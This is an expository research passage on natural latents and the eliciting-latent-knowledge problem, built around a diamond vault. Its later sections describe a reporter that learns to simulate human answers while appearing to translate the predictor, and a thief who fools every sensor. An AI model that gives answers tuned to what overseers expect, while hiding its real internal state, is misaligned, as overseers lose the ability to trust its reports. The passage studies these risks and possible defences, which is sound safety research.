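Their theorem concerns latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Their latent variables may be quite different. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

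Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from seeing the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the detailed motion in one chunk from the motion in a distant one.

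If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. Suppose the two halves of a photograph have only the colour of a bicycle in common, and Alice's latent is that colour. Bob's latent might also include the lighting on the left, but it can't leave out the colour, because the halves would then still be correlated given Bob's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since *X*₂ adds nothing about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if *X*₁ alone determines her latent, and by the same argument *X*₂ alone must determine it too. When both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

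The theorem tolerates small errors. If Bob's latent fails mediation by *ε*ₘ bits and each part of the world leaves up to *ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch was mostly heads. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

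### Whether the theorem rules out harmful mergers

An error of that size could hide the merger that matters most in the vault, between the diamond and its image. Suppose that on 1% of days a thief has taken the diamond and faked the camera image, so the camera shows a diamond every day. Someone who sees only the camera image has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Even with perfect mediation, the theorem allows Bob's latent to leave 0.16 bits of uncertainty. A latent with no information about the diamond would leave only 0.081 bits, so a predictor that tracked the image and ignored the diamond would satisfy the guarantee. The bound averages over all days, but the harm occurs only on the 1% when the image and the diamond differ.

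If more sensors, such as a scale under the pedestal and a second camera, each revealed whether the diamond was there, the diamond would come much closer to being a natural latent, and a predictor that explained how their readings agree would have to include it. But a thief who fooled all the sensors would break the redundancy condition again, so the guarantee is much stronger for things that leave traces in many places than for undetectable tampering. The guarantee is also only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. That function could be too complicated to find, and Bob might never use it when answering a question.

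The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions matters too. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a million-bit channel. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

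An addition to the post proves that one way of constructing latents does keep them close when predictions are close, though the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. Commenters doubted that the example showed a defect. A single clever experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole subject, and people and language models probably don't disagree in the way Alice and Bob do here.

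Noise causes a more ordinary problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two observers who see the same random bit, which is a perfect natural latent. If one observer's copy is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the observers still share 0.955 bits of information, but they can no longer each compute any informative variable from their own copy and be certain that their results match.

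A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out the cost. Let *R*₁ be what the second observation still adds about the concept for someone who has seen the first, let *R*₂ be the reverse, and let *M* be the agreement that the concept fails to explain. Then

*R*₁ + *R*₂ = *I*(Λ; *X*₁, *X*₂) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) + *M*

For example, suppose one observer's bit is wrong 10% of the time. The two observations share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains the connection contains 0.873. With *M* at zero, the remainders add up to 0.342 bits. The post concludes that two observers with different views of the world, whether people or AI systems, never hold exactly the same concept. How much this matters depends on whether the missing bits concern something like the exact shade of the bicycle or something like the one day on which the diamond was gone.

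Real concepts also come in families, but a natural latent is a single variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation sorts latent variables by which observations they help explain. *A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates the theory with points that form four clusters in two groups. One variable gives the centre of each cluster, and a more general one gives the centre of each group.

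If two agents each sort their variables perfectly, a concept in one agent, together with all the more general concepts above it, determines the matching concept in the other. When the sorting is imperfect, some of a concept's information ends up in neighbouring concepts. For example, a model might store under "animal" part of what a person stores under "dog". A researcher who compared only the two "dog" directions could then wrongly conclude that the model lacks a distinction that it stores under "animal".

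### Interpretations that make the answers come out true

Natural latents constrain which concepts a model has, but people still have to connect their words to those concepts. One objection is that training a reporter on human answers won't connect the words to the right concepts, even if the reporter never misstates what it takes the predictor to represent. The argument comes from logic, where an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word and so determines which sentences are true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true under some interpretation.

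Training rewards any interpretation that makes the human answers true. The reporter may connect "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if that fits the answers. Worse, it could learn a general method of working out what a person would say and then finding a reading of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. It would then give the same answers as the human simulator while appearing to translate the predictor's state.

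The worry is realistic, since Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps could match an algorithm perfectly to a language model with random weights. Penalizing complicated interpretations helps rule out arbitrary ones like the eggs, which new questions will usually expose, but not the recipe, which keeps working as long as people keep giving the answers it predicts.

Better replies tie the reporter's answers to the predictor's computation as well as to human judgement. Researchers could change the part of the predictor's state that seems to represent the diamond and check that the predicted video and the reporter's answer change together. An interpretation that used the representation of eggs would fail this test. They could also train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the predictor's internal workings, so that it learns to follow the network's structure.

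Another proposal is to follow each concept from the point in training when it first appears. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones, and a representation's history might determine its meaning in a similar way. All these methods require people to understand part of the predictor already, and the experts' mistakes would pass to the reporter. But the methods remove the freedom that the objection relies on, because an interpretation has to fit more than a list of answers.

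### What a limited set of easy cases can settle

Another objection is that examples people can label will never determine where a concept ends. A surgical robot might need to predict whether a dog will be healthy after an operation that turns its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem well at first but then starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. Turning the dog around would be harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. Labelled examples of ordinary dogs don't show which of these changes matters.

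Some critics of automatic ontology identification tried to use this to prove that it is impossible. They consider a method that always finds a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond its training examples. Researchers could add the new cases to the examples and rerun the method as often as they liked. The method might eventually settle cases so strange that people would have to rethink the concept, and how they did so would depend on their values. The original examples contained no information about values, so the critics suspect that no method can offer both guarantees.

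They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and the repetition may not lead to the outcome they fear. A program that identifies essays about astrology could keep improving forever by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end each time, without reaching a hard case.

The objection also seems to rule out learning ordinary concepts from examples. People and networks learn the boundary between cats and dogs, even though no finite set of pictures strictly determines it, because they start with assumptions about which boundaries are plausible. If one of a million candidate concepts is right, 20 yes-or-no answers can identify it, provided each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. Natural latents are one proposal for which concepts should be candidates.

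This reply works only if the candidates disagree on some case that people can label, but the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every such case. The vault is hard because of the narrow range of the examples, not their number.

A reporter doesn't have to settle every borderline case, however. It could output "unclear" for a diamond taken apart atom by atom and rebuilt. A system that carried out only plans that received a clear "yes" could still protect the diamond without anyone having to decide whether the rebuilt one was the same.

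The remaining difficulty is recognizing the unclear cases. A check for unusual inputs might pass the mirrored dog because it looks like any other dog, and a stricter check might reject a dog that was just lying at a new angle. Researchers could instead refuse every plan whose effects they don't fully understand, but in the vault example, that would exclude many of the plans they needed the reporter to judge.
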